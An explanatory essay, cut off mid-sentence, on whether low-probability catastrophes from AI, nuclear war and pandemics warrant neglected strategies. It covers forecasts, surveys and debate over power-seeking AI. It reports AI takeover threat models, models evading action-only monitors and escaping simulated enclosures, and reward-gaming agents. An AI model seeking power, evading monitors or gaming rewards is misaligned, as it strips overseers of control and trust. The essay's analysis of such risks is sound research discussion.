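# Are neglected and unconventional strategies warranted against low-probability catastrophes?

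## The question, the risks and the argument

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity, for example a tenth or more. Much of the writing on these risks concerns three human-made dangers: unaligned artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers, scientists and donors have argued that these dangers deserve exceptional priority, even over problems that are killing people now. Many of them add that little-tried strategies are worth backing even when each will probably achieve nothing. Some critics think that proponents of this position overstate the dangers. Others accept the dangers but deny that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should outweigh a smaller, certain one. Still others think that the people who act on this reasoning do harm.

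### How the three disasters could kill

An unaligned AI system is a highly capable one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. It need not bear anyone ill will. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early illustration in 2002, which Beard and Torres reproduce in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024), their history of the field. People ask a machine far more intelligent than themselves to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The example is cartoonish, but the reasoning applies widely because almost any goal is easier to reach with more computers, energy and money, and with nobody able to switch the system off. A system that outclassed people at planning and science could secure all of these in pursuit of an unrelated goal. People might then die because they resisted, or because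 the system put the land and energy they depend on to another use, though there is no precedent to check this account against.

A nuclear war would kill people in and around the targets through blast, fire and radiation, but hunger could kill many more. In the early 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled how soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and cause harvests to fail across the world. The atmospheric scientist Richard Turco named the result nuclear winter. Sagan thought human extinction was a real possibility. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war, though he called the matter unclear.

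Natural plagues give some idea of what an engineered one could do. The influenza of 1918 reached almost every part of the globe and killed 50 to 100 million people. A designer could try to combine traits that seldom occur together in nature, such as easy spread, a long period without symptoms and a high death rate. Beard and Torres point out that the gene-editing methods that might one day slow ageing could also help someone build such a pathogen. It could then be released in an attack or escape in a laboratory accident. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, judge that advanced bioweapons could threaten human existence in the coming decades, though they allow that the probability of extinction may be low.

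### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

These disasters could end in very different ways. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe and, by Ord's account, perhaps one in ten worldwide. That makes it a catastrophe, but European civilisation did not collapse, and humanity did not come close to extinction.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts the possibilities into a world without humans, a world without civilisation and a civilisation locked into a terrible form. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives cases where people live on. The survivors of a nuclear war or pandemic could sink to subsistence and never rebuild, or an oppressive regime could use advanced technology to take permanent control of the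 world.

Greaves also shows why extinction alone is an awkward criterion for existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the bad event is *premature* extinction. And if our descendants evolved into a new species with lives as rich as ours, *Homo sapiens* would be gone without anything terrible having happened. Requiring permanence creates a practical difficulty too, because people living through a global dictatorship could not be certain that it was permanent, and so could not know whether an existential catastrophe had taken place. Greaves prefers a forward-looking definition, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of the *expected* value of humanity's future. She suggests 90% as the fraction, but finds 50% reasonable as well.

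For people alive today, a disaster that kills 99% of humanity is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone. Extinction is far worse only if the future generations it would prevent also count, and much of the later dispute is about whether they do.

### Two probabilities that people confuse

A "one-in-a-million chance of saving the world" can mean either the probability that the disaster happens or the probability that a particular effort prevents it, if it would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives the amount by which the effort lowers the chance of disaster.

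Asteroids make a clean example because astronomers can work out the chance of an impact from past ones. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, looks back at the search for large asteroids that began in the mid-1990s. Before the search, the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide would hit the Earth in a given century was about 1 in 5,000. As a placeholder, Newberry assumes a 1 in 20 chance that early warning would avert the harm. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that the search would avert such a disaster. An impact would kill perhaps 1.9 billion people, so the search saved about 19,000 lives in expectation. It cost about $600 million, or roughly $31,600 per life.

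With AI, the proportions may be reversed. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Gowers remarks that in some circles a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme estimate. He does not adopt that estimate, but he has joined the advisory panel of a new institute that aims to bring mathematicians into AI safety. He reasons that if they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more.

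So a disaster can be quite likely even when any one effort against it is unlikely to make a difference. Critics can dispute either probability. Some find AI extinction far-fetched, while others may be very frightened of AI but think that one more research institute will change nothing.

### Expected value and a worked example

The usual way to weigh such long shots is by expected value: the value of each possible outcome times its probability, summed over all outcomes. If an option leads to outcomes worth v₁, v₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

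expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* explains that this formula does not treat catastrophes as a special case. If each death counts equally, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is exactly as bad as one certain death. Many people feel that the small chance of catastrophe is worse, and would pay more to avoid it. The case for long shots depends on counting very small probabilities at full weight, but not on this extra aversion to disaster.

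Take an imaginary programme, with assumed figures, that costs $100 million and lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If the chance was 10%, it is now 9.9999%. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the programme saves

8,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,200 expected lives,

at a cost of about $12,000 each. "Expected" is doing a lot of work in that sentence. In all likelihood the programme saves nobody: either the disaster was never coming, or it comes anyway.

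Whether $12,000 per life saved is cheap depends on the comparison. The United States government will spend about $10 million to prevent one expected death, a sum economists call the value of a statistical life. That is some 800 times what the programme would spend. But Newberry puts the cost of saving a life through the most effective traditional charities at about $3,500, so the programme is less cost-effective than those charities unless the calculation includes something beyond the lives of people now living.

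The assumed price may also be too low. *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, very roughly estimates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.01% would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. If that means 0.01 percentage points and the cost shrinks in proportion, a cut of one in a million would cost between $11 million and $35 billion a year. Each expected life would then cost between about $1,300 and $4.3 million. The imaginary programme is towards the low end of this range, but the range is so wide that the true price is very uncertain.

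### Neglected, unconventional and highly prioritised

A strategy can be neglected, unconventional or high priority without being all three. These properties are easy to confuse because advocates of long shots often recommend strategies that have all of them.

A strategy is neglected when it receives little effort relative to the size of the problem. Tracking comets is an example. Nearly all the work on objects that might strike the Earth has gone into asteroids, although Newberry thinks the remaining danger from comets is about as large. The strategy is still conventional, since astronomers would use telescopes and surveys as usual. It does not rank high as a priority, because comets spend most of their time far from the Sun, where they are extremely hard and expensive to find.

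An unconventional strategy is one that the governments, companies and charities dealing with a risk do not usually use. Private bunkers for surviving a nuclear war are an example. They are hardly neglected, since an industry builds and sells them, and few people who compare the world's problems would rank them near the top.

States that practise nuclear deterrence treat it as a very high priority. They have devoted money and talented people to it for decades, and nothing about the approach is unconventional. An argument that a danger deserves more attention therefore doesn't by itself justify unconventional strategies against it, and the fact that a plan is unconventional is no evidence that it is good.

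### Where the argument came from

Before Bostrom's 2002 paper changed the field's focus, writers had mostly discussed particular threats and the deaths they would cause. Bostrom grouped together all outcomes that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential, and proposed a rule that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding all of them.

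Two years later Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, approached the subject as an economist might. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a long and often exasperated review of Posner's book *Catastrophe*, finds four claims in it. The worst risks are likely enough to deserve serious study. They get too little attention for their severity. Cost-benefit analysis can handle them even when the probabilities are little better than guesses. And the analysis favours doing substantially more. (Posner set aside superintelligent machines as a threat that needed decades more science.)

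Posner valued the loss from human extinction by asteroid at $600 trillion. He counted six billion deaths, doubled that number to include future lives, and valued each life at $50,000, a deliberately low figure. A smaller asteroid, two kilometres across, might kill 1.5 billion people. For this more likely event he used a more normal $2 million a life, which gives a loss of $3 quadrillion. The world was then spending about $4 million a year on the danger, which would equal the expected annual loss if the annual probability of such an impact were about 1 in 800 million. The estimated probability was much higher, 1 in 250,000, so Posner concluded that the world was spending too little. Parson agrees with that conclusion but objects to the method, because it compares the size of a risk with current spending and ignores what more spending would achieve. If nothing can reduce a risk, nothing should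 be spent on reducing it, however terrible it is.

In 2007 Jason Matheny supplied the missing step for one danger, asteroids, by estimating what a plan to detect and deflect them would cost and achieve. Newberry later revised this estimate. In 2013 Bostrom returned to the subject and calculated what a tiny reduction in the risk is worth if future generations count. Ord made the case to a general audience in a 2020 book. He holds that humanity's power has exceeded its wisdom since the invention of nuclear weapons, and that the present few centuries are the most dangerous in its history so far.

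By then the argument had the support of a movement, effective altruism, which tries to find, by evidence and calculation, where money and work do the most good. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded its main organisation in Oxford in 2011. Its followers practise cause prioritisation, comparing whole problems, such as malaria and nuclear war, to decide which should get additional effort. Some are also longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a leading moral priority today, but many are not. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA press kit*, between 2012 and 2023 more than 60% of the grant money from organisations linked to the movement went to global health and development.

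The case for prevention does not rest on longtermism alone. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* defends much higher public spending on ordinary cost-benefit grounds, with no appeal to the far future.

### The six premises

Put together, the argument for backing neglected and unconventional strategies needs six premises:

1. The disaster is likely enough to matter.
2. The loss would be immense.
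3. A small cut in the probability of the disaster counts in proportion to its size.
4. Extra effort does cut the probability, and cuts it most where few people already work.
5. Unusual strategies are among the best ones available.
6. Acting on this reckoning does not do greater harm.

The imaginary programme's value depends only on how far it lowers the probability of the disaster, but the argument still needs a premise about how likely the disaster is, because no programme can remove more risk than there is. If the chance of extinction were one in ten million, no amount of spending could lower it by one in a million.

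The argument also depends on some premises more than others. Someone who thinks unusual strategies are mostly poor can still prioritise nuclear war or AI, and put the money into diplomacy or ordinary safety engineering. Doubts about whether a programme would do harm are more serious, because its expected value includes the ways it could backfire. If the $100 million is as likely to raise the chance of extinction by one in a million as to lower it by that much, the expected number of lives saved is zero, however many lives are at stake.

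## How likely the catastrophes are judged to be

The first of the six premises is that the disaster is likely enough to matter. No AI system or nuclear war has ever killed a tenth of humanity, so we can't estimate the probability by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Estimates draw on base rates, near misses, models of the steps to disaster, surveys of experts and forecasting tournaments, often several at once.

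### Estimating something that has never happened

Base rates, which measure how often similar events have happened before, work passably for estimating the risk of natural plagues. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, centuries of records imply roughly a 25% chance of a major plague per century, which a forecaster can lower to allow for modern medicine.

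Estimates of the risk of nuclear catastrophe depend on which past events count as similar. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, describes forecasters arguing over this in 2022. No nuclear attack had killed a tenth of humanity, so many put the base rate at zero. Others counted any hostile use, which gave one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether Hiroshima and Nagasaki were counted separately. The choice could change the result by a factor of ten or more. Some of those who started from zero applied the statistical "rule of three", under which an event that has not happened in n years has an annual probability below 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 77 years, that gives an upper limit of 3.9% a year. At that rate, a nuclear catastrophe before 2100 would be almost certain, but the true rate could equally be close to zero.

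Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so some forecasters use them to estimate risk. They list the false alarms and crises of the Cold War and guess how likely each was to end in war. If there were ten, and each had a 1 in 20 chance of ending in war, the chance of at least one war was about 40%. At 1 in 500, it was 2%. Nobody can observe the true probabilities, and governments may still be keeping some incidents secret.

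A third method splits the path to disaster into steps and multiplies their probabilities. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, sets out the best-known example for AI, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. By 2070, he estimated, there was a 65% chance that people could build AI systems able to plan and act strategically, and an 80% chance that they would then have strong incentives to use them. He gave 40% to the next step, that systems which seek power in unintended ways would be much easier to build than safe ones, yet still attractive to deploy. Finally, he gave 65% to some of those systems going on to seek power on a scale that does, say, a trillion dollars of damage. So

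0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

and Carlsmith's figure for an existential catastrophe, which takes further steps, was about 5%. The weakness is that each factor is itself a guess and the errors compound. Raising all four by ten percentage points turns 14% into 25%, and lowering them by ten turns it into 6%.

Surveys collect many people's guesses, but the results depend on who answers and how the question is worded. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median probability they gave that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity was 5%, and a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that an audience at Harvard, asked nearly the same question before the event began, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%.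 People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are presumably not typical. Wording can also change the answers a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median dates for the "full automation of labor" and for machines that can do most jobs as well as a typical human were more than 69 years apart.

Forecasting tournaments use prizes, discussion and people with a track record. But the track records come from questions about the next year or two, and nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to learn from it. Even when a long-range forecast can be scored, the result may not show who forecasts better. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, tested how much experts' advantage over non-experts depended on how history happened to go. The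 experts would have looked better if Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, but they would have lost their advantage if there had been a nuclear war before then.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest forecasting tournament on these dangers. Its 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. (Hadshar's summary gives these two numbers the other way round, but its own table has 88 superforecasters answering, so there cannot have been only 80.)

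The participants worked from June to October in four stages. They made their own forecasts, then shared, debated and revised them in teams, and each team wrote up its main arguments. Long-range forecasts were hard to reward for accuracy, because few people would wait until 2100 for a prize and nobody could collect one after extinction. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the closest predictions scored highest. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

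A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. "Extinction" meant a population below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
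| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The expert figures for AI and nuclear weapons come only from specialists in each subject, about 30 for AI and 13 for nuclear weapons.

The organisers left engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information, and asked about them in a separate survey afterwards. The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.8% from an engineered pathogen and 1% from a natural one. The estimates for extinction were 0.01% and 0.0018%, respectively. For dangers that humans do not cause, such as asteroids, the estimates were 0.05% for catastrophe and 0.0043% for extinction.

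Both groups' estimates were far below Ord's. In 2020 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at 10%. His definition is broader than the tournament's and his deadline is later, but these differences can hardly explain the whole gap between his estimate and the superforecasters' 1%.

The organisers hoped that the two groups would persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when forecasting a future too distant for them to be proved wrong soon. The people most worried about AI fit this account because their long-range forecasts were extreme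 but their short-range ones were not, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Participants had more mundane explanations. Some complained in the online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* about hastily written notes, slow replies and how hard it was to change anyone's mind in a comment thread. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought that having 59 questions left too little debate on each. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he found that many superforecasters thought recent AI progress was hype.

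The expert group was not a neutral sample either. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the movement has long taken a strong interest in these risks. The participants who were best at guessing other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. This may be only weak evidence that the lower estimates are sounder, because superforecasters did better at guessing mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

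Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI underfunded.

### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Four questions were about AI performance, three on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and one on when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, which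 came in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

Both groups instead overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts may simply expect technology to advance quickly, which would have made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

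Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either a simple rule that extended the existing trend or one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Accuracy was not clearly correlated with people's estimates of long-run risk.

This removes one reason to prefer the superforecasters' low figures, the idea that better forecasters are less worried. But it doesn't support the experts' high figures. The four AI results are closer to one surprise than to four, because they all came from the same general improvement in language models. Most participants in both groups also already expected human-level AI by 2100. They disagreed mainly about what would happen after that, and test scores are poor evidence on that question.

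### Newer estimates for nuclear war and pandemics

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert gave 5%, the median superforecaster 1%, and a sample of the American public 10%. The typical participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires. The median expert also thought that a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which they gave a 25% chance of happening by 2030, would roughly double it.

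In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. In 2024, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill ten million people, about one person in 800, by 2045. The second probability ought to be higher because the threshold is much lower. The participants and dates differ, but this inconsistency suggests that a difference of a percentage point between such forecasts means little.

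Older forecasts have not proved clearly accurate or inaccurate. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but the median estimate implied an 80% chance of that.

There is less evidence on engineered pandemics. The tournament's two groups broadly agreed about ordinary outbreaks, and both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. For deliberately designed pathogens, forecasters have no comparable record of past outbreaks to draw on. The institute's 2025 review still listed a study of expert views on bioweapons as future work, so the superforecasters' 0.8% is one of the few figures from a structured exercise.

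### What AI researchers expect

The newest large survey of researchers points to a higher risk from AI than the tournament did. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers in 2024, mostly academics with no company affiliation, and published the results in September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and that 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% gave a chance of 10% or more, depending on the question.

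These figures may be too high if worried researchers are more likely to answer. A reader objected in the discussion of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, that only about 15% of those invited took part in the 2023 survey. Researchers who think the subject is silly may never have opened the survey.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked a different question in *What are AI researchers worried about?* and got a very different impression. When they asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. Of the 4,260 researchers in the survey, which also ran in 2024, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology.

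The two surveys are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are certain to happen. But the contrast may mean that many researchers who give a high probability when asked seldom think about the danger otherwise. Self-selection affects both surveys, and fewer than 8% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited started theirs.

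Expert estimates of catastrophic risk need careful reading because "catastrophe" can mean many things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They judged that, on current trends, 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. However, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to qualify, and a bad cyberattack might cost that much without threatening civilisation. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates of about that size from language models, but these add little because the models' training data probably included the published surveys.

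Some people close to the technology now give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at around 50%. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. People who speak out are an unrepresentative group, but they are no longer just a handful. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand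 or control it.

### Whether AI catastrophe is still a low-probability event

A follow-up survey gives a rough idea of how far the progress since 2022 should raise the tournament's forecasts. Superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2070. Their median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

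Recent evidence makes the assumption look much safer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, they can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

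A superforecaster who had doubted only the speed of progress should therefore move from about 0.2% towards 1%, still well below the typical AI researcher's estimate. To go much higher, the superforecaster would also have to doubt that people could keep such systems under control.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When testers told them to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the institute the same month, describes two OpenAI models breaking into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although with their safeguards off and no active defenders. Testers assigned the tasks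 in both cases, so the results show what the models can do but leave open what they would do unprompted. They do weaken one of the reassuring arguments from 2022, that people would see the danger and keep AI away from critical systems, because a system that can break into a network does not need to be given access.

AI researchers' median estimate is now at least 10%, so "low-probability" is a poor description of their view. The term fits the superforecasters' view of extinction from AI, at least as of 2022, and fits their view of extinction from nuclear war and engineered pathogens even better.

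More evidence could narrow the disagreement, because it is mostly about what will happen and why. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to map the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists seldom differed over current facts or values. For instance, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

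### Whether the numbers mean anything

Some critics think nobody should ask researchers for these probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that a single figure hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute also casts doubt on the estimates. Members of the public who estimated extinction risk as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave figures about a million times lower than those who used percentages. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible, but even an effect a thousandth as large would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

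Williams and colleagues reply that words convey probabilities less clearly than numbers do. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs put the chance of success at 30%, but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers took the phrase "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. Williams and colleagues concede that a number can suggest more certainty than the forecaster has, and advise experts to state their confidence alongside it.

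A government that refuses to estimate the probability of a catastrophe still acts as if it had an estimate. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would cut the risk of human extinction by a tenth. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3,300 trillion, so the programme is worth its cost if the probability of extinction is above about 1 in 330,000. A government that agrees the programme would work but rejects it as poor value is treating the probability as lower than that.

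Very rough estimates are good enough for a decision like this one. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI and the experts' 3% are both more than a thousand times the threshold, so the government does not need to decide who is right. Rough estimates are much less useful for choosing between dangers. By Ord's estimates, an engineered pandemic is 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas the median superforecaster thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. A donor who can fund work on only one of the two therefore cannot rely on published probabilities to choose between them.

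## The view that the risks are overstated

People who call these risks overstated may mean that extinction is very unlikely, that even a disaster killing a tenth of humanity is very unlikely, or that alarm does more harm than good. Evidence for one of these claims often gives little support to the others. In *So, what's the beef with AI?*, Orsi (2026) does not take seriously the talk of AI wiping out humanity within five to ten years, but adds that the future does not have to look like *The Terminator* to be awful.

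Extinction is much harder to bring about than mass death, so it needs a separate argument. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave 82 million people, roughly the population of Germany. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live in scattered places and very different circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no group anywhere would adapt and survive. Permanent disempowerment, however, could come about gradually, without anyone dying, as people handed more and more decisions to machines. Showing that some people would survive an AI disaster therefore does not address the fear of a permanent loss of control.

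### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted in print that AI will cause human extinction since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance between one in five and one in three, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, and they exchanged long open letters instead. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker accepts that AI has real dangers but calls most extinction scenarios preposterous, beginning with the "paperclip maximiser", an AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips.

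Pinker first argues that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power, on a scale that runs from animals to dull humans, clever humans and finally a machine that knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. For example, an AI cannot deduce the result of a drug trial that nobody has run, however fast it thinks.

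Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his case doesn't depend on anything so grand. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will at some point surpass humans. He agrees that progress will eventually level off, but sees no reason for it to do so just short of human ability. He also defends the idea of general intelligence, noting that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and that researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. The AI models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in either.

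These correlations are a good answer to the claim that intelligence is only a bundle of separate skills, but they don't address the point about experiments. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, cites the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having beaten even the weakest human professional to never losing to the strongest. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules specify exactly what each move does. An AI trying to build a factory or a weapon would have to wait for materials and test results. These delays could slow its progress a good deal, though they would not limit what it could eventually do.

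Pinker's expectations about the pace of AI progress have held up poorly. By Alexander's account, Pinker has doubted since 2019 that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. In 2022 both men debated whether larger language models would overcome GPT-3's failings. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) recalls that Pinker was more impressed by the model's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Alexander expected larger models to stop making errors like GPT-3's failure to add one trophy to two. Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 did.

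In the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), Pinker said ChatGPT was capable of astonishing feats. He also noted that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would improve exponentially. The length of task that AI can complete has since grown exponentially, doubling every few months by METR's measure. Alexander adds that an internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

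This record is a reason to distrust any argument that AI will stay weak. But Pinker also has doubts that would still apply if AI surpassed people at everything. He doubts that an AI would want power, that people would carelessly hand it control, and that anyone can reason reliably through so many hypothetical steps.

### Whether a capable AI would seek power

Gowers describes the debate over AI extinction as a stack of layers, with the objections that occur to everyone first at the bottom, the standard replies above them, the answers to those replies above that, and so on. He says his own doubts belonged to the bottom layer until recently. In January 2025 he discussed the danger for three hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of it. Gowers's main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He is still too uncertain to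 recommend any position, but he now thinks that people who dismiss the danger for bottom-layer reasons should answer the standard replies.

Pinker has made a similar objection, mocking the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". He argues that evolution gave humans both intelligence and a competitive streak, but engineers need not build the two together. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* gives the standard reply that Pinker has overlooked instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal.

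The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power is useful for many goals but denies that an AI would therefore pursue it disastrously. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that predicting catastrophe requires showing that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Very few humans want that much power, and most find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

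People usually try to close this gap by arguing that AI systems will have the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that slightly wrong goals would not be enough. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or care so much about something else that nothing could outweigh it.

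Researchers have examples of training gone wrong, but Thorstad thinks these errors mostly reflect very simple systems. One agent, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run trials. When Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, it refused on moral grounds.

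The GPT-4o test is weak evidence because it shows only that a model can recognise what its makers would object to. The worry is that a system could recognise this and still do what they object to when nobody was checking. Thorstad himself notes that a system trying to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put the case for power-seeking on a mathematical footing. They modelled an agent that moves between states, each of which carries a reward, and defined the power of a state s as

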